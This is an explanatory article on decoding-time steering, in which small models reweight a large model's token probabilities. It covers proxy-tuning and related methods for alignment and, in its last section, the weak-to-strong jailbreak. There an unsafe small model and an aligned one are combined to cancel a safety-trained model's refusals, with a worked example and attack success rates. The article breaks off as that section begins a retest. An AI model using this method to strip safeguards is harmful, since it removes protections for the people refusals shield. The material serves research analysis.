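# Small models that steer large ones during text generation, as a jailbreak and as a safety tool

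## How a small model can change what a large model says

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Decoding-time guidance techniques change those probabilities just before the pick. In the form relevant to AI safety here, a second, much smaller model determines the change, and the large model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay the same.

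Researchers have used the same arithmetic both to make large models safer and to jailbreak them. Guided by a small safety-trained model, a large model that never had safety training starts to refuse harmful requests. An unsafe small model can instead get a safety-trained large model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, which is a jailbreak. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups this kind of steering with other methods that act during decoding, such as adjusting a model's internal activations or searching through candidate continuations.

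### From logits to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, explain the basic step with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network reads the phrase and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

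$$p(\text{token}) = \frac{e^{\text{logit(token)}}}{\sum_{v} e^{\text{logit}(v)}}$$

The probability of "all" is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44. The other three words get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The token distribution is the full set of these probabilities, given the text so far. Adding 5 to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between logits.

The system still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which makes the output repeatable but generic and often repetitive. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, but a real vocabulary has so many unlikely tokens that one is drawn often enough to produce strange sentences. Practical systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens or lower the "temperature", which means dividing every logit by a number below 1 before the softmax. At a temperature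 of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, if the chosen token was "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Each distribution depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced, and ordinary generation never revises earlier tokens. Changing a single token can therefore alter the whole answer. For example, a reply that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal even if nobody changes the probabilities again.

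### Base models and aligned models

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not answer the prompt. In an early GPT example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asks for a French translation of "The small dog" and the model outputs an English sentence about the dog crossing the road.

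Further training produces an aligned model, one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the network on instructions paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the response that people or another model preferred relative to the other. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

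Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and through them its token distributions, but usually leaves its vocabulary alone. This makes a base model easy to compare with its aligned version. When both are given the same text, the differences between their distributions show what fine-tuning changed at that point. After a harmful request, for instance, the aligned version gives far more probability to a refusal prefix, opening words such as "I cannot" that usually lead to a refusal. Measuring such a difference in a pair of small models takes little compute, and guidance then applies it to a large model.

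### The reweighting rule

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, gave the rule in the form that later work took up. It involves three models. The large model is the one to steer. The expert is a small model whose token probabilities push a token up, and the anti-expert is a small model whose probabilities push it down. All three compute a distribution for the same next position, and then

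$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(\text{token}) \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{anti-expert}}(\text{token})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, the software divides each result by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The exponent α is the guidance weight. At α = 0 the small models have no effect, and larger values strengthen their influence.

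Suppose a large model is about to answer a harmful request, and only three first words are possible. The large model gives "Sure" the highest probability. The expert, a small aligned model, gives "Sorry" by far the highest probability. The anti-expert is the base version of that small model.

| Token | Large model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | New probability, α = 1 | New probability, α = 0.5 |
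|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.167 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

With α = 1, "Sorry" scores 0.10 × 8 = 0.80, "Sure" scores 0.70 × 0.167 = 0.117, and "The" scores 0.067. These scores add up to 0.983, so "Sorry" gets a probability of 0.80 / 0.983, or about 0.81. With α = 0.5, the rule uses the square root of each ratio, so the 8 becomes 2.83 and "Sorry" gets a probability of about 0.41, almost the same as "Sure".

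Implementations usually work with logits. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the division into subtraction, so the same rule reads

$$p_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})\big)$$

where each *z* is a model's list of logits. A model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants, so the two forms agree exactly. The difference between the two small models' log-probabilities for a token is the log-ratio. In the example it is +2.08 for "Sorry" and −1.79 for "Sure".

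The division lets a weak model steer a strong one without reducing it to the weak model's level of ability. Where the two small models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the rule neither favours nor penalises that token. For example, if neither small model knows a historical date, their distributions over possible dates will be similarly vague, the ratios will be close to 1, and the large model's better-informed distribution will stay mostly unchanged. In practice, fine-tuning also shifts the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the intended behaviour, and the rule copies those shifts too.

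Nothing in the formula marks one direction as safe. Swapping the expert and anti-expert is the same as changing the sign of α. Applying the rule to the α = 1 result from the table with the two models swapped multiplies the probabilities by 6, 3 and 1/8, and rescaling returns them to exactly 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the swapped pair is applied to the original large model instead, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.87 and that of "Sorry" falls below 0.003. The exact reversal requires the full distribution, because multiplication can't restore a token whose probability the software has already cut to zero.

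### Measuring the change

Papers in this area often report how far one distribution has moved from another, and the usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For distributions *P* and *Q*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Let *P* be the steered distribution at α = 1 and *Q* the large model's original one. The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*), weighted by the probabilities in *P*. "Sure" contributes 0.119 × ln(0.119/0.70) = −0.211, "The" contributes −0.073, and "Sorry" contributes 0.814 × ln(0.814/0.10) = +1.705, for a total of about 1.42. At α = 0.5 the same calculation gives 0.34, so halving the guidance weight cut the divergence by about three quarters in this case.

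The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so a paper has to state the order. For α = 1, the divergence is 1.25 from the original to the steered distribution and 1.42 in the other direction. Researchers have also computed it at each position in an answer to find where a base model and its aligned version differ most. This led them to use the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few output tokens.

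### What the method requires

The rule needs the large model's probabilities, ideally for the whole vocabulary. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the parameters, has them. Customers of a closed model see only what the company's interface returns. In 2021, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the top 100 tokens at each step, which was enough for Liu and colleagues to steer GPT-3 Ada by reweighting those tokens. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which gives an untuned large model the behaviour of a small tuned one. The GPT-3.5 interface it used returned only the top five tokens. That interface also couldn't continue a partly written answer, so proxy-tuning could steer only one token per question, the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

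Since then access has narrowed further. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error a developer can expect from GPT-5-series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI's interface documentation says only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, but the error message is specific. If a model returns no probabilities, outsiders can't apply the rule to it, though the company that runs it still can, as can anyone with an open-weight model.

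The three models must also share a vocabulary, because the rule combines scores entry by entry. If entry 509 is "ld" in one vocabulary and something unrelated in another, adding the two scores is meaningless. Cutting one model's text along another's token boundaries doesn't solve this. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with OLMo2-1B, a small open model. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always turns " world" into one token. After "Hello", the model gives that token a probability of about 0.03. If the text stops at "Hello wor", the probability of "ld" is only about 0.0005, because the tokenizer never split the word that way during training.

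Hayase and colleagues combine models with different vocabularies by converting each model's token distribution into a distribution over the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. The program finds all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. All models have bytes in common, so their predictions can then be combined. With two OLMo2-1B models as expert and anti-expert, Hayase and colleagues steered the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different vocabulary. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small expert on its own. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to open-ended instructions, its win rate rose from 0.88% to 33.5%, the same as the expert's. Steering therefore doesn't require a shared vocabulary,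 though generating byte by byte takes more steps than generating whole tokens.

Finally, running three models at every step slows generation, because each needs its own forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits. Liu and colleagues timed this with a pair of 7-billion-parameter guides. Generation took about 2.4 times as long when the large model had 13 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as long when it had 70 billion, because the guides were then a smaller share of the computation. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. A pilot version that ran the three models on separate processors was about as fast as an ordinary tuned model, but it needed more hardware.

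Steering fewer tokens also reduces computation. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene only where the model's probability is spread over many possible next tokens, because they see these as the points where an answer can go in different directions. They report the best balance of alignment and efficiency when steering 20% to 80% of tokens. With strong base models such as Qwen3, steering 20% was enough to match or beat heavily post-trained versions.

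### DExperts and contrastive decoding

The rule began as a way to control tone. DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", builds on the product of experts, a method Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002 for multiplying probability distributions together. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Large, with an expert that modelled non-toxic online comments and an anti-expert that modelled toxic ones. They gave the system 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the results. Plain GPT-2 had a 52% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation among the 25. The chance was 12% with the smallest expert and anti-expert and 13% with the largest, so using larger ones did not help on this measure.

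Text sampled from a non-toxic expert alone still had a 46% chance of a toxic continuation, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two guides. Human raters saw a smaller effect than the classifier did. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse. However, they compared randomly drawn continuations, while the classifier's figure is based on the most toxic of 25.

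A second experiment showed that the steering can be reversed. The guides were models trained on positive and negative film reviews, and GPT-2 on its own continued the prompts positively about half the time. The large pair of guides raised the positive share to 94% at α = 3.2 and lowered it to 4% at α = −3.2. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, steering towards the positive worked only 36% of the time. The paper acknowledges that any such detoxification method could also be used to generate hateful text.

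*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) followed with a different goal, to produce better prose. It builds on the observation that small models are more repetitive and incoherent than large ones. The method scores each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small "amateur" model, for example OPT-13B minus OPT-125M. Neither model needs extra training. Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens.

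The raw difference can favor very unlikely tokens, however. In one of the paper's examples, the absurd token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is nearly 40,000, so the token got the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of that of its top choice.

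The general rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it also multiplies by the large model's own probability. At α = 1, the score for "NetMessage" would fall to about 0.0001 before rescaling. At α = 2, the ratio is squared and the score is about 4, which is higher than many sensible tokens would get. To prevent this, DExperts discards the large model's least likely tokens before adding the guides' signal.

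Liu and colleagues point out that proxy-tuning can be read as either DExperts or contrastive decoding. It takes the large model's logits, adds those of a small tuned model, and subtracts those of the same small model before tuning. In the DExperts reading, the difference between the two small models is the effect of tuning, which the method adds to the large model. In the contrastive decoding reading, the difference between the large model and the small untuned one is the effect of larger-scale pretraining, which the method adds to the small tuned model.

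## Proxy-tuning: giving an untuned large model the behaviour of a small tuned one

Meta released its Llama-2 models in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and published both a base model and an aligned Chat model at each size. This let Liu and colleagues test proxy-tuning cleanly, by steering a large base model with the small pair and comparing the result with Meta's own Chat version of that large model. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the expert and Llama-2-7B as the anti-expert to steer the 13B and 70B base models. The guidance weight was 1 in the main experiments, and decoding was greedy. The expert received each question in its usual chat format, while the base models received plain text.

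The first problem in the GSM8K test is about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The 13B base model answered "$16" without showing any working. The steered version subtracted the eggs she eats and bakes with, multiplied the rest by the price, and got the correct answer of $18.

### How close it came to direct tuning

Liu and colleagues used three other test sets. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer beat one from an older OpenAI model. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In ToxiGen, the prompt lists hateful statements about a group of people, and the model should decline to add another. A classifier trained for the purpose judged whether the output was toxic. These are the scores at the 70B size, in per cent:

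| Test | 70B base | 7B Chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

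The last column divides the improvement from proxy-tuning by the improvement from direct tuning. Liu and colleagues report an average of 88% for the 70B model and 91% for the 13B model. (The rounded scores in the table average 87%.)

The share of toxic continuations fell from 70.4% to 0.1% at 13B and from 67.4% to zero at 70B. This was the paper's only safety benchmark, and the small chat model had already scored 0.0% on it by itself. The result shows that a small model's refusals can carry over to a model ten times its size, but not how the steered model would handle requests for dangerous information or how much over-refusal it would inherit.

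By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap, compared with the 88% average for proxy-tuning. Most of the gap therefore consists of things a small chat model can already do, such as answering the question at all. The large base model adds 9 points on GSM8K, 5.5 on AlpacaFarm and 3 to 4 on TruthfulQA, which is the difference between the second and third columns of scores.

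The average is most misleading for arithmetic. The steered 70B model solved 32.0% of the GSM8K problems and the directly tuned one 51.8%, so proxy-tuning closed barely half the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models. At 13B the scores were closer, at 26.4% and 32.4%. The same expert steered both models, and the shortfall was larger for the larger one.

On TruthfulQA's open questions, proxy-tuning beat direct tuning. At 70B, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and it was only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage what it has learned, while steering at decoding time leaves that knowledge intact. There is reason to doubt this, because in the same table direct tuning won by 9 points on the multiple-choice version of the test, and the 7B chat model alone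 scored higher on the open questions (81.3%) than the 70B chat model (79.6%). Some of proxy-tuning's advantage may therefore come from the small expert's cautious way of answering.

### What the large model contributes

In the contrastive decoding reading, the formula starts from the small tuned model:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{expert}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same formula at about the same time in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places, as the question requires, but not the right city. The small base model spreads its probability over two possible cities and his year of birth. The large base model gets the facts right but doesn't keep to the question.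 Subtracting the small base model from the large one leaves a signal favouring the correct city, and adding that signal to the small tuned model gives a correct answer that keeps to the question.

On this reading, proxy-tuning should help only when the larger base model has something useful to add, and Liu and colleagues found that for Python code it mostly doesn't. They used CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on code, as the expert and measured how often at least one of ten attempts at a problem worked. On CodexEval's 164 problems, steering raised the 13B base model's score from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the small expert scored 68.9% by itself. Across two model sizes and two test sets, the steered model beat the expert only once, when the 70B model reached 70.7% on CodexEval.

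Their explanation is that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised. Size can still help with code, since the 70B model trained directly on code scored 89.2%. Probably the difference between two general-purpose base models contains little information about programming, and the large model's extra capacity helps only when that model is itself trained on code.

The large model did help on narrower tasks. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on trivia questions and another on GSM8K's practice problems, and used each as an expert. Steering with the mathematics expert raised the 70B base model's GSM8K score from 9.6% to 53.9%. The expert alone scored 40.6%, and a 70B model trained on the same problems scored 67.9%. On trivia, the steered model scored 62.7%, close to the directly trained model's 63.1%. GSM8K solutions also put four hash signs before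 the final answer, and more than 99.7% of the steered answers followed this unusual format. The large model had never been trained on it, so the small models' influence was strong enough to make even very improbable tokens the most likely.

People who hold a large model's parameters can instead use LoRA, which freezes those parameters and trains a small set of added ones. At 70B, LoRA beat proxy-tuning by 12.6 points on trivia and 9.1 on GSM8K. At 13B, it scored higher on trivia but 11.5 points lower on GSM8K. Training the 7B expert took about a fifteenth of the time that LoRA needed for the 70B model on the same hardware. Proxy-tuning therefore best suits users who lack the resources to train the large model or can't access its parameters.

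Liu and colleagues used the top five token probabilities from GPT-3.5, an example of the second kind, to steer its answers to multiple-choice questions about recent news. For the expert, they further trained Llama-2-7B on news articles retrieved for the test questions themselves, which made the conditions unusually favourable. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small but statistically significant gain. On their own, both small models were far less accurate than GPT-3.5, with the expert scoring 37.2% and the anti-expert 28.4%.

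### Which tokens change

Proxy-tuning left the base model's top token unchanged at most positions. It changed the top token at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens worked poorly because the base model tended to go back to repeating itself endlessly once the steering stopped.

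For each token the steered 13B model chose, Liu and colleagues measured how much steering had raised its probability above the base model's. In the equations of GSM8K answers, the average rise was 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 to the right. Writing the left side, say 16 − 3, means deciding what to calculate, while the right side has only one correct value. So steering affected the choice of steps more than the calculated values.

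On TruthfulQA, the tokens that gained the most probability came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly influences reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge. These phrases are consistent with that conclusion, but TruthfulQA's questions are built around misconceptions and would bring out similar phrases in any well-tuned model.

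They also varied the guidance weight from 0.2 to 2.0 on the same questions. Truthfulness kept rising with the weight, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell, probably because a stronger push towards the chat model also makes the steered model decline more questions. Whoever runs the system can choose the weight for each use without retraining, depending on whether truthful or informative answers matter more.

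### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues call their version emulated fine-tuning. They derived the formula from reinforcement learning, treating the log-ratio as a reward, and used it mainly to test whether a given ability depends on pretraining or fine-tuning. The formula makes this possible because it can combine pretraining at one model size with fine-tuning at another, while ordinary training does both at the same size.

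They compared two mixtures. "Up-scaling" adds the effect of small-scale fine-tuning to a large base model, which is the same as proxy-tuning. "Down-scaling" applies the difference between a large tuned model and its base version to a small base model. They tested the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families on 256 prompts from a set of everyday conversations and 256 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness and factual accuracy.

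Up-scaling mostly improved factual accuracy, giving nearly 70% of the gain from replacing a small tuned model with a large tuned one, while down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the common view that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns how to answer from fine-tuning, but they also show that a large model learns something from fine-tuning that a small one does not.

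The factuality scores depend on GPT-4's judgement. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and paid human raters agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained an error. Mitchell and colleagues then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 is more reliable than hurried raters, but the scores still contain a fair amount of error.

In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, then blended the two log-ratios in adjustable proportions. Changing the proportions traded one quality smoothly against the other. Applying the blend to the 70B base model gave more helpfulness for a given rate of harmful answers than at 7B. Training normally fixes this balance before release, but this method lets whoever controls the decoding set it at generation time.

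The up-scaled model and the small tuned model gave nearly the same distribution at most positions and differed greatly at only a few. In a reply about the calories in chopped cauliflower, one of these was in the calorie figure. Because the two agree so often, the small tuned model can speed up generation by drafting a block of tokens, which the other two models check at once, keeping everything up to the first disagreement. With Llama-2, this made up-scaled generation nearly 2.5 times as fast, with identical output.

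### Retests on newer models

Llama-2 is an old model family, and its chat models had far less training in mathematics and code than their successors. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) retested proxy-tuning on Llama-2 and two other families, as a baseline for a rival method. Over 11 tasks with up to 200 questions each, proxy-tuning averaged 53.2% on Llama-2, compared with 56.7% for the directly tuned large model. The corresponding scores were 61.2% and 74.4% on Google's Gemma-2, and 36.3% and 39.2% on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The directly tuned models were tested on larger samples of the same tasks. In all three families, proxy-tuning did better on average than either the large base model or the small tuned one.

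Fei and colleagues used only each model's top 100 tokens, which may have lowered proxy-tuning's score. But on Gemma-2, a cruder method that averages two models' probabilities did better, at 65.9%. They also point to a difficulty with Llama-3, released in 2024. Post-training taught its small model so much that the large base model has less to add. The tuned 8B model solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems without examples to follow, while the 70B base model solved 39.7%.

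Researchers have since applied the formula to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B reasoning model. The large model's average over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, which was also higher than the small model's average. A 32B model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples averaged 60.2%, so steering closed only 30% of the gap between the unsteered model and the trained one.

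A larger guide recovers more of the gain from tuning the large model directly. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used small Qwen-2.5 guides trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. With a 32B base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, a 1.5B guide recovered 40% of the gain, a 7B guide 82% and a 14B guide 95%. The 1.5B figure is probably too low, because that guide was used with a prompt format it hadn't trained on. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, even the 14B guide recovered only 62%. The 7B guide did better with a 14B base model than with the 32B one. This fits the Llama-2 results on GSM8K, where mathematical ability transferred, but less fully when the guide was much smaller than the model it steered.

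Part of the shortfall may arise because the expert is trained alone, but its output is combined with that of two other models at generation time. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 remedy called Consistent Proxy Tuning. This method also adds the difference between the large and small base models' logits to the expert's during training, so the expert learns to correct the combined prediction and not just its own. This requires querying the large model at every training step. Xie and colleagues reduce the number of queries by running the large model on about 1% of the examples and training a statistical model to estimate its output on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% for the pretrained models to 86.9%, with 1.38% of the queries that the full method needs.

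### Guides from another model family

The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025, allows the guides to come from a different model family. Besides the gains on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2, their two OLMo2-1B guides raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 27.8% to 59.5%. The expert alone scored 35.2%. Guessing would get about 25% on these four-option questions, so the base model's low score probably came more from difficulty with the question-and-answer format than from a lack of knowledge. The guides supplied the format, which let the larger model's knowledge show in its answers. That may also be why the steered model only tied with its expert on AlpacaEval 2, where the style of an answer counts for more.

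Hayase and colleagues see a pair of guides as a way for developers to apply the same training to any number of base models without repeating it. The method requires tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent sequences of bytes into tokens, but most current open models use such tokenizers.

Zhang and colleagues used a rougher method, matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. Their Qwen guide improved the mathematics scores of large models from Meta, the Allen Institute and LG by as much as 25.9 points. Neither group tested whether refusals transfer between model families in the same way.

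## Weak-to-strong jailbreaking: the same arithmetic used to remove refusals

Proxy-tuning gives a large untuned model the refusals of a small aligned one, and the same arithmetic can remove refusals from a large model that already has them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues did this in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), using two small models, one aligned and one that answers harmful requests. They used the DExperts rule, with the unsafe small model as the expert and the aligned small model as the anti-expert.

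Suppose that, given a harmful request, the large model assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05. The small aligned model assigns them 0.98 and 0.02, and the small unsafe model assigns them 0.20 and 0.80. At α = 1, the rule multiplies the large model's probability for "Sure" by 40 and for "Sorry" by about 0.2, which gives "Sure" a probability of 0.91 after rescaling. The small aligned model's probabilities approximate the large model's preference for refusing, so dividing by them cancels most of that preference.

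The guides matter much less later in an answer. When Zhao and colleagues compared safe and unsafe models token by token, the distributions differed most at the start and grew more alike as the answer went on. The ratio between the two small models' probabilities therefore moves towards 1, and the large model's own predictions hardly change. By then the text already begins like a compliant answer, so the large model tends to continue it as one. Zhao and colleagues call the attack an automated form of prefilling, which means fixing the first tokens of a model's answer and letting the model continue. Unlike ordinary prefilling, the attack uses the guides to adapt the opening to each request.

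Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, gave a mathematical reason why the rule works. They treat safety training as a distortion of the distribution a model would otherwise have. They assume that the small unsafe model's probabilities are right on average for the undistorted distribution, and that the small aligned model correctly predicts, on average, what the large aligned one will do. Under these assumptions, the rule improves the large model's expected log-probability for the undistorted next token by at least the KL divergence of the small unsafe model's distribution from the small aligned model's, and no other rule can guarantee more. Where the two small models agree, the guaranteed improvement is zero, which fits the fading influence. Real models meet these assumptions only roughly, and Lu and colleagues present the distortion as a modelling choice rather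 than a description of what safety training does.

### The results and how to read them

Zhao and colleagues attacked five open models from three model families. The two main benchmarks were AdvBench, with 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, with 100. They counted an attack as successful if the response matched none of a list of refusal phrases. GPT-4 separately rated a random 30% of the responses for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the AdvBench results:

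| Large model | Success without steering (%) | Success with steering (%) | GPT-4 rating without steering | GPT-4 rating with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.3 | 99.4 | 1.05 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.2 | 99.2 | 1.00 | 4.07 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | 2.39 | 4.21 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | 3.12 | 4.23 |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | 3.37 | 4.54 |

Steering succeeded on 99% or 100% of MaliciousInstruct requests for every model. The Llama-2 models still complied at least 96.5% of the time when given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The attack was less reliable with two 1.3-billion-parameter guides, which together had 3.7% as many parameters as the 70B target, but it still succeeded on 74% of AdvBench requests.

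Only the two Llama-2 models show a collapse of safety training. The other three already complied with most requests before steering, so their final rates near 100% are weak evidence of the attack's effect. Steering did make their responses more harmful, raising each model's harmfulness rating by more than a point, even where it barely changed how often they refused.

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases is also a crude way to measure compliance. In one test, GPT-4 translated 200 questions into French, and the unattacked Llama-2-13B appeared to comply with 38% of them by this measure. Yet a model that scores responses for harmfulness gave these answers an average of 0.90, lower than the 1.12 it gave Llama-2-13B's answers on AdvBench, where almost all were refusals. The list probably missed many refusals written in French.

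The weakness of the list also affects comparisons between attacks. An earlier attack that only varies the sampling settings succeeded about 95% of the time against Llama-2-13B, but its GPT-4 rating was only about 2.5. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary base model as the unsafe guide, the success rate was lower, at 39.8%, but the rating was higher, at 3.44.

The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If GPT-4 gave refusals a 1, as it did almost everywhere for the unattacked Llama-2 models, and gave every other answer a 5, the average would be only 2.6. Either the average leaves out refusals, or the phrase list counted some harmful answers as refusals, which would make the success rate for base-model guides too low.

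Taken at face value, that rate was between 35% and 40% on both Llama-2 models and both benchmarks. So the near-perfect results depend on a small model that someone has deliberately made unsafe. A base model steers less precisely because it differs from its chat version in many ways besides refusing. It may not answer the question at all, and the log-ratio transfers that tendency to the large model too. Emulated disalignment, a related attack, still relies on the contrast between a base model and its aligned version.

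### What the attacker gains from the large model

The unsafe 7B guides complied with 96.5% to 99.6% of AdvBench requests by themselves, so steering a large model adds almost nothing to the compliance rate. Steering may still improve the quality of the answers. GPT-4's average rating was 3.47 for the Llama-2 guide's answers, 3.84 for the steered 13B model's and 4.07 for the steered 70B model's. On two broader benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench, the steered 70B model beat the guide by about 3 points on success and by 1.03 and 0.60 on the separate harmfulness score.

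Zhao and colleagues argue that the large model is not just copying the small model that guides it, because the wording of the two models' answers overlaps little. The overlap was between 0.16 and 0.21 on BLEU, which measures shared phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. But the answers may still say much the same thing in different words, since they scored 0.79 to 0.87 on a measure of similarity in meaning. A high harmfulness rating also does not show that an answer is correct.

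Questions with known answers make a better test. Lu and colleagues took a 70B Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics, and used small guides to remove the refusals. On mid-level problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the small model that answers mathematics solved 37% by itself. The steered large model solved 56%, and a 70B model without the refusal training solved 52%. On the hardest problems, the small model solved 10%, the steered model 26%, and the ordinary 70B model 22%. Each test had only 300 problems, so the steered model's small lead over the ordinary 70B model could be due to chance.

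Those scores come from the plain log-ratio rule. Zhao and colleagues' version scored lower, at 46% to 51% on the mid-level problems and 11% to 15% on the hardest, partly because it produced fewer final answers. Both versions beat the small model, though the second did so less clearly on the hardest problems, which supports the claim that steering can recover abilities the small model lacks. However, a model trained to refuse mathematics has had much less safety work than a commercial release, so its refusals may be easier to remove.

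### Retests on newer models

Lu and colleagues retested the attack on Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in late 2024, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used 200 requests each from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks. They scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to classify whether a response fulfills the harmful request. This is a stricter standard than checking that the response contains no refusal phrase.

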